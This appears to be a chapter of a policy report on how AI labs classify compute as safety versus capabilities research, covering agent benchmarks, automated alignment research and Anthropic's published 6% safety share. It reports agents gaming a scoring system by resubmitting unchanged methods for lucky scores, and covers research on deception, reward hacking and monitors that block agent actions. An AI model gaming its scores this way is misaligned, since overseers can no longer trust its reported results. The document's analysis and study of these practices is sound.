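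*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on replicating 20 recent machine-learning papers without using the original code. The papers' authors helped write the marking schemes, which contain 8,316 pass-or-fail items, and a language model marks the attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in the main experiment, at 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who held or were studying for machine-learning doctorates scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts, while o1 scored 26.6%.

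Both teams proposed their tests as measures for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and warned that automated research could advance faster than safety work. They also published their code, which other developers soon used to show that their agents performed well. *AutoMLGen* (2025), on improving coding agents, describes MLE-bench as the usual test of this ability. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses a cheaper version of PaperBench, which grades the code without running it, to evaluate a new way of representing research knowledge for agents.

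*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) goes further by using synthetic engineering tasks for reinforcement learning, which improves the model itself and not just its scaffold. It places itself in the line of work that MLE-bench began. Chan and colleagues didn't build the sandbox and can't be blamed for it, but within two years other researchers had turned a kind of task meant to warn of automated AI engineers into a way of training them.

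### Why evaluation might count as safety work

A company can't apply a capability threshold without measuring the capability. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, welcomed OpenAI's plan mainly because it specified in advance how test results would affect release and further development. Such a plan needs tests that people trust, and it needs them while models still score badly, because nobody can design a test and a safeguard in the week a model becomes dangerous.

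Measuring an agent's capabilities carefully takes work that a quick product comparison may skip. OpenAI pointed out in 2024 that GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. A company that tested only with its own weak scaffold would underestimate what outsiders could do with the model after release.

Outsiders also need the tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives results from its own runs on 484 of the 500 tasks, which were possible only because OpenAI published the tasks. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", a judgment that would have been much harder to reach about a private test. Scores on a test for a dangerous capability should rise when the capability does, so it is not an objection to these tests that their scores rise with general capability, even though that property made some safety benchmarks suspect.

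### Why it might not

The strongest evidence against counting all agent evaluation as safety research comes from OpenAI's job advertisements. A February advertisement, OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments* (2026), describes a team whose work steers training, safety and launch decisions, and lists SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench and PaperBench among its products. An undated version on the company's site, OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments*, places the role in the Agent Post-Training team, which it calls "where new model capabilities get made". The hire will create reinforcement learning environments and help steer the largest training runs, and the advertisement credits researchers in this role with the same three tests.

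The job advertisement shows that "evaluation" in a compute report could include building training environments, but it doesn't show that OpenAI trained on SWE-bench Verified. A company may sensibly hire the same kind of person to build evaluations and training environments, and the skills of the seven people who worked on all three tests would be useful for either.

Training can use far more compute than testing. One attempt at every MLE-bench contest takes up to 1,800 GPU-hours in total. Training a model on the same contests, with 1,000 attempts at each, would take up to 1.8 million GPU-hours. If a company classified both as evaluation, it would count the training compute as safety research.

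Additionality is also doubtful. SWE-bench was already one of the most popular tests of its kind before OpenAI improved it, and any company selling a coding agent has to know whether the next version is better than the last. Such a company would pay for tests like these even without a safety-share pledge. It would have less reason to pay for testing whether a model can copy itself to another machine, or for keeping good coding tasks away from the people who train its models.

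### Separating safety evaluation from development evaluation

A company could start by recording who receives the results. If a run's results go to the people who rate a model's risk, the run is arguably safety work, even if marketing later quotes the number. If a product team runs the test every night to choose between training recipes, that run is development. SWE-bench Verified results had more than one audience. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that recommends risk ratings, reviewed the company's Preparedness results, while customers read coding scores in launch announcements. This method can therefore classify individual runs but not the test as a whole.

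The company should also decide in advance whether the tasks, close copies of them or their scoring code may be used in training. If they may, the work should count as capabilities work. SWE-bench Verified does badly on this criterion because its tasks came from public code and nobody could reliably keep them out of training. After the audit, OpenAI recommended password protection and strict filtering to remove marked test files from training data. Starace and colleagues kept a separate set of tasks for internal use, which could help if the training teams can't open it. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the results, but a company could give an auditor a private copy.

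Finally, someone should be able to say what a bad result would change. SWE-bench Verified is weakest on this point, because under the 2023 framework even a perfect score would have supported only a Medium rating, and Medium models could be released. A test that can't stop a release can still count, because an early warning is useful if it starts preparations, as o3-mini's rating did. But before running the test, the company should write down what score would trigger a response and what that response would be. The blogger thezvi noted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the framework relies on OpenAI honoring its spirit and not gaming the metrics. It relies on this even more when the link between scores and ratings is vague.

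Tests for the High level can have greater consequences because, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, the company doesn't deploy a model at that level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. MLE-bench and PaperBench are closer to measuring the relevant ability, but neither paper specifies what score would amount to High. Chan and colleagues say only that a model solving "a large fraction" of MLE-bench could probably do many open-ended machine-learning tasks.

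By these standards, the 2024 review by 93 developers has a fair claim to be safety research, because OpenAI stated the review's purpose beforehand and the review corrected an error that could have hidden a dangerous ability. The runs for system cards also count, though they used little compute. Runs to improve a coding product don't count. The test's claim to be safety research weakened in early 2025, once a model had passed the Medium risk threshold and OpenAI had stopped tracking autonomy as a separate risk.

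Suppose the invented lab spends one of its three units of agent evaluation on private tests whose results go to a risk committee with a written threshold, and the other two on comparing training recipes. Only the first unit should count toward the promised safety share.

OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro instead of SWE-bench Verified and reports results from its public portion. OpenAI's audit had already found some exposure there, though it was rarer and milder than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. If companies also start competing on that score, the public tasks will probably be of little use to a risk committee within a few model generations.

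## Building automated alignment researchers

MLE-bench and PaperBench test whether an agent can do machine-learning research. Some safety researchers want to build agents that can do this research and use them for alignment. A company that counts building such agents toward its safety share could count a large part of its research program as safety, because an agent that can study how models deceive people can probably also study how to train models faster.

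### The plan and the case for it

OpenAI's Superalignment team, announced along with the company's 20% promise, set out in 2023 to build what OpenAI called a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The team planned to then use a great deal of compute to scale up the work and align more capable systems step by step. Before trusting the first such researcher, the team would have to find a way to train it on tasks that people struggle to judge, and then search it for bad behavior. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to confirm that its methods caught them.

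Jan Leike argued in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) that researchers could build a system that helps them find better alignment techniques, instead of having to solve alignment once and for all. He explained his team's later plan in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Some of an alignment researcher's tasks are ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as coding an experiment and reading the results, while others are specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiment would improve human oversight. Leike expected the field to automate the engineering anyway, so he wanted his team to automate the rest. He was aiming for 99% or 99.9% of all tasks, because people who only have to do the last 1% can get 100 times as much done, while automating half the tasks would only double their output.

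The scarcity of human researchers is a strong argument for automating alignment research. Carlsmith says in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that learning to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of difficult work, possibly in very little time, and that human researchers are slow and few. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Leike says in a later post, *Alignment is not solved*, that people don't need to align a superintelligence themselves if they have a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it.

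### The objection and the replies

Filan suggested to Leike that an automated alignment researcher might already be dangerous, because it has to be smart, creative, able to plan, and very good at thinking about misalignment. Leike himself then raised the concern that a model able to take over much of alignment research could also run experiments on using compute more efficiently, and that its developers could use the results to train a much more capable model soon afterwards.

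Another critic of OpenAI's plans thought a company could either build a system that was better at alignment research than at capabilities research, or build a general research system and use it only for alignment. The critic doubted that a company would stick to the second option, because product incentives would push it to speed up everything.

Leike replied that large training runs take months, so alignment researchers could use the system in the meantime. He also said it was unclear how many easy efficiency gains remained. And because many more people work on capabilities than on alignment, he thought alignment would gain more if both groups benefited equally from automation.

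The last reply depends on what "equally" means. Suppose 90 people work on capabilities and 10 on alignment. If agents multiply everyone's output by ten, the groups do the work of 900 and 100 people, and the capabilities effort is still nine times as large. If each group instead gets 90 agents that each do one person's work, alignment effort grows tenfold while capabilities effort only doubles. So Leike's reply holds only if the company gives alignment many more agents per person. Building the agents doesn't secure that kind of allocation, which is what a safety-share pledge is supposed to do.

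He also pointed out that an automated alignment researcher doesn't have to compete in a market. OpenAI could train it on small, separate tasks, which would make it less capable than a system trained on whole projects but still very useful. This is probably the best reply, since a deliberately limited agent would be less useful for capabilities research. But in the 2026 cases below, the companies used their general models.

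Agents may also help capabilities research more than alignment research because its results, such as a faster training run, are easier to check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that important parts of alignment research are vague and hard to supervise, so agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The company would then be confident in a model it had failed to align. Leike replies in *Alignment is not solved* that automated audits can already measure some of the progress, and that researchers could write and refine a scoring guide for other areas. Such a guide would make alignment research easier to check, though someone would still have to judge whether the guide was good.

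### Three activities under one label

A company that says it is building automated alignment researchers may be training a more capable research agent, building tools and tasks for agents, or running existing agents on alignment questions.

Training a more able research agent has by far the largest capabilities externality. Writing experiment code and working out why a run failed take the same skills in safety and capabilities research, and every team in the company can use the same trained model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of how much Claude models could speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Also in April 2026, Anthropic published a study by Wen and colleagues in which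 Claude agents investigated how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, but better Claude models clearly help with both safety and capabilities research.

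In 2023 Leike told Filan that he wasn't personally working on making a model smart enough to do research, because many others were. So even by the plan's own reasoning, the compute for that training looks like capabilities compute, and the company would have used it anyway. There is a stronger case for counting training an agent to be honest about the flaws in its own experiments as safety research, although a capabilities team would want that too.

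How much safety tools and tasks also help capabilities work depends on how specialized they are. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent framework, with published code, that automatically reduces safety failures such as sycophancy. A test for sycophancy does little to help someone train a better coder, but a program that schedules experiments and shares results among agents is useful to capabilities researchers too. Research tasks, like agent evaluations, can also be used as training material.

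Running an existing agent on alignment questions usually does the least to advance capabilities, because no new model has to be built and the output is mostly an answer about alignment. But the agent may still discover something that also improves capabilities, as happened with process supervision, and the company could train its next research agent on the transcripts.

### Ten failures and a capability check

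*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence so far. Anthropic published the study in August under a slightly different title. It used an existing model, Claude Opus 4.8, as the researcher. Agents running on that model tried to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

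For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, and five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the model, and the agents shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard. They weren't allowed to use benchmark data or copy behavior from a stronger model, and a monitor read their code before each run.

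Chen and colleagues scored a method on three to five benchmarks per failure. On each, they calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

If the untrained model scores 40% and the trained one 85%, the method has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean of these percentages across the benchmarks, which rewards improving all of them. Closing 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks gives a score of 43%, and a method that fails to improve one benchmark scores zero however well it does on the others.

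The methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced misbehavior in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke it. A later check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. If a company counted the whole project as safety research, the compute for those reruns would count too.

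Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly lowered scores on tests of knowledge, math or instruction following. A method that made the model more capable would pass this check. Checking only for lower scores was reasonable for a study of whether safety training does damage, but an auditor looking for capabilities externalities would also have to check for improvements.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures together in an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. This is close to what Leike's team had in mind, a model helping to align a stronger one. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. The winning solution used only about 2,400 training examples. If this result held more generally, alignment training would become much cheaper, and the company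 could spend the savings on anything.

TechCrunch's *An Anthropic researcher just gave us a peek at self-improving AI* (2026) presented the August study as an early look at AI systems training other AI systems. The headline is fair, because someone could replace the safety benchmarks with coding tests and keep most of the system, which Anthropic has published. In a small comparison with one run per condition, removing the forum cut the share of the gap closed on sycophancy from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the literature survey cut it from 29.4% to 20.7%. The forum and the survey would presumably help capabilities researchers too. The runs themselves are still clearly safety research.

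### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had up to eight hours per idea. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Their ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

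The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' best result came from roughly 150 scored attempts. Taking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the top method look better than it is. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They see it as evidence for a division of labor in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. They add that researchers at leading labs might have had better ideas with more time and stronger incentives.

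The scoring probably widened the gap too. A person whose method improved every benchmark but one scored zero and had no chance to revise it, while an agent could see the score and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

The chart in Anthropic's summary of the deception result shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and the people closing 20%. This comparison needs care because the 85% averages the agents' final results over several runs, while the 20% averages the results of six researchers' ideas. Anthropic also says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal above 60%.

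Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200, while five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, not counting the GPUs or the people who built the system. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. Every agent had read the same human-written literature, though, so this doesn't show that human ideas are useless. The result also provides little evidence about the vaguer problems that worry Bowkis and colleagues, because the study covered only failures that researchers could already measure.

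### OpenAI's research intern

About a week later, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI is aiming for a fuller automated researcher by March 2028, to advance "deep learning and alignment".

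In 2023 OpenAI's goal was an automated alignment researcher. In 2026 it is an automated AI researcher, and OpenAI offers alignment as one of its uses: "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher." This is the reverse of the objection that an automated alignment researcher could also do capabilities work, and it is just as true. OpenAI doesn't call the intern safety research, and rightly so, because the system is general. But under a loose definition, a company in OpenAI's position could count part of such a system as safety research.

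By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly says this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. In the last six months, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People therefore still supply most of the alignment-specific judgment that Leike wanted to automate in 2023, while automation has moved faster in the engineering work he expected others to automate.

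On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but researchers' use of other models grew enough to offset about 85% of the drop. Leike had argued that automation would make it easier to move GPUs from capabilities to alignment when alignment fell behind. Compute does seem to move easily, but here it moved to whatever research was still allowed, and OpenAI doesn't say how much of that was alignment.

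### One platform, four safety shares

Suppose that in a later year the invented lab still has 100 units of compute and builds one agent platform for all its researchers. Developing it takes 20 units: 14 to train the research agent, 4 for general tools, and 2 for tests and monitors that only the alignment teams use. Running the agents takes another 30 units, 6 for alignment projects and 24 for capabilities projects. The remaining 50 units go to capabilities work that doesn't use the platform.

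| How the lab charges the 20 units of development | Safety units | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| All to capabilities | 6 | 6% |
| Only the alignment-specific parts to safety | 8 | 8% |
| In proportion to use | 10 | 10% |
| All to safety | 26 | 26% |

Only the last method meets a promise of 20%. The lab could defend that method by saying it built the platform for alignment research, and the people who proposed the project might sincerely believe that. But capabilities teams do four-fifths of the work on the platform, and this method lets them use it without paying for any of its development.

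Charging in proportion to use seems fairest, and companies often divide other shared costs this way. Alignment accounts for 6 of the 30 units of use, so it takes on a fifth of the development cost, or 4 units. But the safety share then rises whenever the platform gets more expensive. If the lab moves another 20 units from its other capabilities work to training a better agent, the share goes from 10% to 14% without any additional alignment research. The share also depends on the reporting period. If only alignment teams test the platform for the first three months, a report covering those months would charge the entire development cost to safety.

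Counting only the alignment-specific parts toward the safety share avoids most of this problem. This rule follows from additionality, because the lab would have trained the agent and built the general tools for its capabilities teams anyway. The rule gives too little credit to an alignment team that caused the lab to build the platform. Such a team could ask for more, but it should have to show from planning documents that the lab wouldn't have built the platform otherwise.

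### Agents, tokens and compute

To charge in proportion to use, the lab has to choose a measure of use. Suppose it runs 1,000 agents on an average day, and that running the model takes up 8 of the 30 units of compute while the agents' experiments take up the other 22:

| Measure | Alignment | Capabilities | Alignment's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Tokens a day | 400 million | 1.2 billion | 25% |
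| Compute, including experiments | 6 units | 24 units | 20% |

The alignment agents in this example write fewer tokens each, perhaps because they spend more time waiting for experiments. Their experiments are also smaller: an agent in the August study used one GPU for half an hour at a time, while a capabilities agent might start a training run on hundreds. In another lab, alignment agents could use more compute than capabilities agents, since a single agent studying the internals of a very large model can use a lot. The invented lab's safety share is 14% if it divides its development costs by number of agents, 11% if by tokens, and 10% if by compute.

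The number of agents is the easiest of the three measures to inflate. One agent can hand parts of its task to five others, and the lab can then report six. In the August study, each attempt began as a fresh session with a file of notes from earlier ones, so someone could count the attempts as one researcher or many. Token counts are steadier, but a token from a large model takes more compute than one from a small model, and neither agent counts nor token counts include the experiments. OpenAI's post uses agent-workdays, the price of tokens and GPU allocation for different purposes, and it doesn't split any of them between safety and capabilities. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic published a safety share of compute for research carried out by AI.

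If a company promised a share of its compute, it should count compute, including what its experiments use. If it promised a share of its research labor, hours of agent work are closer to what people would have understood by that, but the company would have to decide how to count subagents' hours before it started counting.

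## Anthropic's published safety share for July 2026

Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research and development compute for safety work in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The company published the figure on September 17, 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also measures how much of the company's research AI performs and how well the company oversees its AI agents.

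The 6% is a measurement rather than a promise, so Anthropic had no target to reach by counting more work as safety research. The figure it volunteered is also low compared with the 20% OpenAI had promised and the 25% sought in later proposals, although those percentages have different denominators. The 6% matches the invented lab's share on the narrow reading only by coincidence.

### What counts as safety, and out of what total

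Infobae lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation tests among the work Anthropic counted as safety. A Reuters story on KSL.com reports that Anthropic counted compute as capabilities compute if it advanced safety and capabilities equally, and called its figures conservative for that reason. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese account that includes more of the caveats, describes a stricter rule, under which no work that improves both counts as safety.

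The two versions could give quite different shares. A project that a manager considers two-thirds safety and one-third capabilities would count as safety under the first version but not under the second. The first is probably closer to what Anthropic did, because excluding everything with some benefit to capabilities would also exclude much alignment research. But the first version requires someone to judge whether a project's benefits are equal, and it isn't clear from either account who made those judgments. Both versions err in the direction recommended by Westover and Sheffield, who would rather count harmless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds up AI.

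Anthropic's publication also describes a much more detailed classification, which is separate from the method behind the 6%. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records and Slack messages and grouped them under 542 headings. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and separate Claude graders rated how automated they were. The result was that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. This classification measures who does the work and doesn't determine which compute counts as safety.

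The share is of compute for AI research and development, which excludes compute used to serve customers. In Dean and Larsen's example company, research takes 68% of all compute, so 6% of research compute would be about 4% of the total. 凤凰网 adds that Anthropic's calculation also leaves out compute used for safety classifiers, which is stricter than counting it.

Training runs for new models are probably in the denominator. One of Anthropic's caveats is that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, and the company would have had little reason to say this if it had left training out. If so, a single week is an unreliable sample. Suppose a lab uses 6 units of compute a week on safety and 94 on other research, including 40 on one large training run. If the run ends and its processors are moved to serving customers, the safety share rises from 6% to 10%, although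 the safety teams use no more compute than before. Something like this could have happened at Anthropic in July. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training an unreleased model that month, but doesn't give the day.

The caveat about compute is fair but limited. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives a related one, that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute. If a quarter of a lab's researchers worked on safety and used 6% of its research compute, the safety share would be 25% by staff and 6% by compute, and both figures would be correct. Each capabilities researcher would be using about five times as much compute as each safety researcher.

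Low use can also mean that a team asked for more compute and didn't get it, as Kahn's sources said happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team. The percentage is the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require knowing how much compute the safety teams requested, how long their jobs waited and how often managers refused their requests.

### The second figure

Anthropic also published a figure of 12%, and press accounts disagree about what it measures. Reuters, Infobae, 凤凰网, Business Today and the Israeli newspaper Globes, in *אנתרופיק מציגה*, describe it as the safety share of the compute used for AI-driven research, meaning research that AI agents carry out. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) says AI-driven research made up 12% of all Anthropic's research compute, which would make the figure a measure of automation rather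 than safety.

The first reading is very likely right. Five accounts in four languages agree on it, and all five report the same two figures together, first the safety share of all research compute and then the safety share of the AI-driven part. EconoTimes published its version more than five weeks later.

Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports more loosely that 6 to 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. The range is understandable, but "monitoring" is misleading, because monitoring agents is an operating cost, as it is at OpenAI, and is separate from alignment and interpretability research. Anthropic does monitor its agents heavily. About 30,000 of them work on its main internal platform at any one time, and a monitor checks each action before an agent carries it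 out. In August the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 out of a billion.

If the 12% is a safety share, it also limits how much of Anthropic's research compute can be AI-driven. Call that fraction *a*, and let *s* be the safety share of the remaining research compute, in percent. Then

12a + s(1 − a) = 6

Assuming Anthropic classified both parts the same way, *a* can't be more than about half, because *s* can't be negative. The safety share of the rest is 4% if agents account for a quarter of the compute, and 2% if they account for 40%.

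Agents may do proportionally more safety research than people do, but the same numbers could also arise because the two shares have different denominators. Suppose a lab uses 100 units for research, 6 of them for safety. People manage a training run that takes 50 units, and agents do everything else. Safety is then 6% of all research and 12% of AI-driven research, only because the second total excludes the training run.

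### How far the boundary moves the number

Much of Anthropic's other research compute probably goes to post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into a useful assistant, and some goes to evaluation. A company could call part of either one safety. It could include the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, the repair of training environments in which models cheat, or tests of coding ability that feed into a risk report. The amounts moved in this table are invented, and only the 6% comes from Anthropic:

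| Points moved into safety | Safety share | Portion of the other research compute that moved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | None |
| 2 | 8% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 11% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 16% | 10.6% |
| 14 | 20% | 14.9% |

Reclassifying about a tenth of the lab's other research compute as safety would raise the safety share from 6% to 16%, and reclassifying about a seventh would raise it to 20%. The total would stay at 100 because the lab would only be moving compute from one column to another, without having to run any new experiments.

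The share is this sensitive because the safety category is much smaller than the capabilities category. If a lab mistakenly counts 5% of its safety compute as capabilities, the share falls from 6% to 5.7%. If it counts 5% of its capabilities compute as safety, the share rises from 6% to 10.7%, and 44% of the reported safety compute is for capabilities. An auditor with limited time should therefore start with the largest jobs in the safety column.

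The shares rise further if the lab also leaves a 40-unit training run out of the denominator on the grounds that it is production. A share of 6% becomes 10%, 11% becomes 18%, and 16% becomes 27%. The last figure exceeds the 25% in the later proposals, although Anthropic's rule would put the same allocation at 6%.

Anthropic's cautious rule therefore makes the July figure useful as a baseline. EconoTimes reports that the company discussed reserving resources for safety as one possible way to slow AI development, and Anthropic says it would expect its numbers to shift if companies coordinated on pacing. If it ever promises a share, the July figure will show roughly what it was doing beforehand, which is necessary for testing additionality. But a low baseline is also easy to improve on. Anthropic could meet a promise to double the share from 6% to 12% by relabeling 6 percentage points of post-training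 as safety, unless it recalculated the July figure under the new definition.

### The three categories of 2023

Anthropic once had a category for work of this kind. *Core Views on AI Safety*, its March 2023 essay, divides the company's technical research into capabilities, alignment capabilities and alignment science. Capabilities research makes models better at any sort of task. Alignment capabilities research develops new ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, including RLHF and Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its answers according to written principles. Alignment science, which includes interpretability, studies whether models are really aligned and how well the training methods work.

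Of the three examples of safety work reported in 2026, interpretability and evaluation tests fit alignment science fairly well, at least if the tests are about alignment. The third, alignment, could cover both alignment science and alignment capabilities. But the essay acknowledged that alignment capabilities methods are often economically valuable, and under the 2026 rule, work that advances safety and capabilities equally counts as capabilities. So the disclosed category is probably alignment science plus whatever part of alignment capabilities Anthropic judged to be mainly about safety. Ordinary RLHF for the next Claude model would almost certainly fall outside it.

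Someone who counted both alignment categories as safety would get a higher share from the same compute, and could cite Anthropic's own essay in support. If alignment capabilities research accounted for ten percentage points now filed under capabilities, this method would give a safety share of 16%. The ten points are again invented, but Anthropic could supply the real figure by reporting that research on its own line. Readers could then decide whether to count work such as Constitutional AI as safety research or product development.

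The essay also argues that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems, which would justify a much higher safety share. Anthropic repeats this view in its agenda for the Anthropic Institute, the part of the company that studies AI's effects on society. If so, a company has to train frontier models to do its safety research, and could count part of that training as safety. Anthropic can't have counted much of it that way if its published share was 6%. The argument may be a good reason for a safety-minded company to build frontier models, but it is a poor basis for a safety share because it would make every large training run partly safety research.

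### What outsiders can check

At present, outsiders can check the arithmetic and compare the definition with later ones. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's argument that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development. An auditor can verify the amount of compute by counting processors and comparing the count with power use and purchase records. The purpose of a job is much harder to verify, because a training run uses the same electricity whether someone files it under safety or capabilities.

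Before companies published compute figures, outsiders could count their papers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviews the safety research that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024, and sorts the papers by approach. The review helps show which safety problems the companies work on in public.

The number of papers is a poor measure of compute, however. A theoretical argument, which may need no processors, counts as much as an experiment on a company's largest model. The roughly 1,600 half-hour training runs in the August study by Chen and colleagues took only about 800 GPU-hours in total, not counting the agents. A single pass through MLE-bench can take more than twice that.

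Selective publication also makes Anthropic's safety share look higher. *Core Views on AI Safety* says that Anthropic generally doesn't publish capabilities research, because it doesn't want to speed up AI progress. A company that publishes all its safety research and none of its capabilities research has a safety share of 100% when measured by published papers. Other companies withhold capabilities results for commercial reasons, which has the same effect. They may also withhold some safety results, such as details of how to defeat their safeguards, but probably far fewer.

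Anthropic plans to improve checks by embedding evaluators from several outside organizations. It says they will have access to processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and will monitor metrics such as those it published in September. To check the 6%, they would need the log of jobs with the original labels and enough information about each project to relabel a sample themselves. They should also be free to publish the share they get, even if it differs from Anthropic's.

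### METR's review

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data that autumn for another purpose. Its review, published on November 5, looked at how fast the company's AI development was speeding up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR analyzed about 11 weeks of data, from mid-August to late October. METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

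*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces METR's summary of the information it received, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in many areas, headcount, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research.

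METR asked whether progress had accelerated, how much of that was due to AI, and whether anything would soon slow it down. It did not examine the safety share, and neither its main findings nor the summarized list of data mentions compute for safety research. Anthropic redacted the detailed list, so METR may have seen relevant records, but its review does not confirm the 6%.

The review shows how much an outside check depends on its terms. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, said the company removed details of what was driving the speedup because they were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check,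 and said the review was separate from the planned embedded evaluators.

That reasoning applies much less to a safety share. Knowing that 6% of compute went to safety, or that an auditor would have put it at 5%, helps a competitor very little in training a better model. Project names might be sensitive, but Anthropic could remove them and leave the totals and the reasons for disagreement.

METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. This shows that a reviewer with internal access can find problems in a company's public account that its readers couldn't. It isn't evidence that the safety share is wrong, because it concerns a different document and a different quantity.

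METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, so Anthropic seems to be getting more progress from its compute. A steady compute share doesn't measure that. Suppose 94 units of compute for capabilities research produce twice as much progress as they did a year earlier, while 6 units for safety research produce 1.5 times as much. The safety share would still be 6%, but safety research would have fallen further behind capabilities research.

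### Disclosures by other companies

OpenAI's disclosures in the same months measured other things. In November it published its models' perplexity after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who proposed it as a way to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity may help outsiders track capabilities, but it doesn't show how much compute OpenAI uses for safety. Neither do the reports on unexpected AI behavior that Reuters says OpenAI promised in September to publish regularly, or its earlier figures for GPUs moved off Astra.

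Anthropic wants other companies to publish similar measurements. Business Today reports that Anthropic also acknowledges there are no standard methods, so another company's figure might not be comparable. If another lab reported 16% next year, it might be doing far more safety research than Anthropic, or its figure might include ten percentage points of post-training that Anthropic leaves out.

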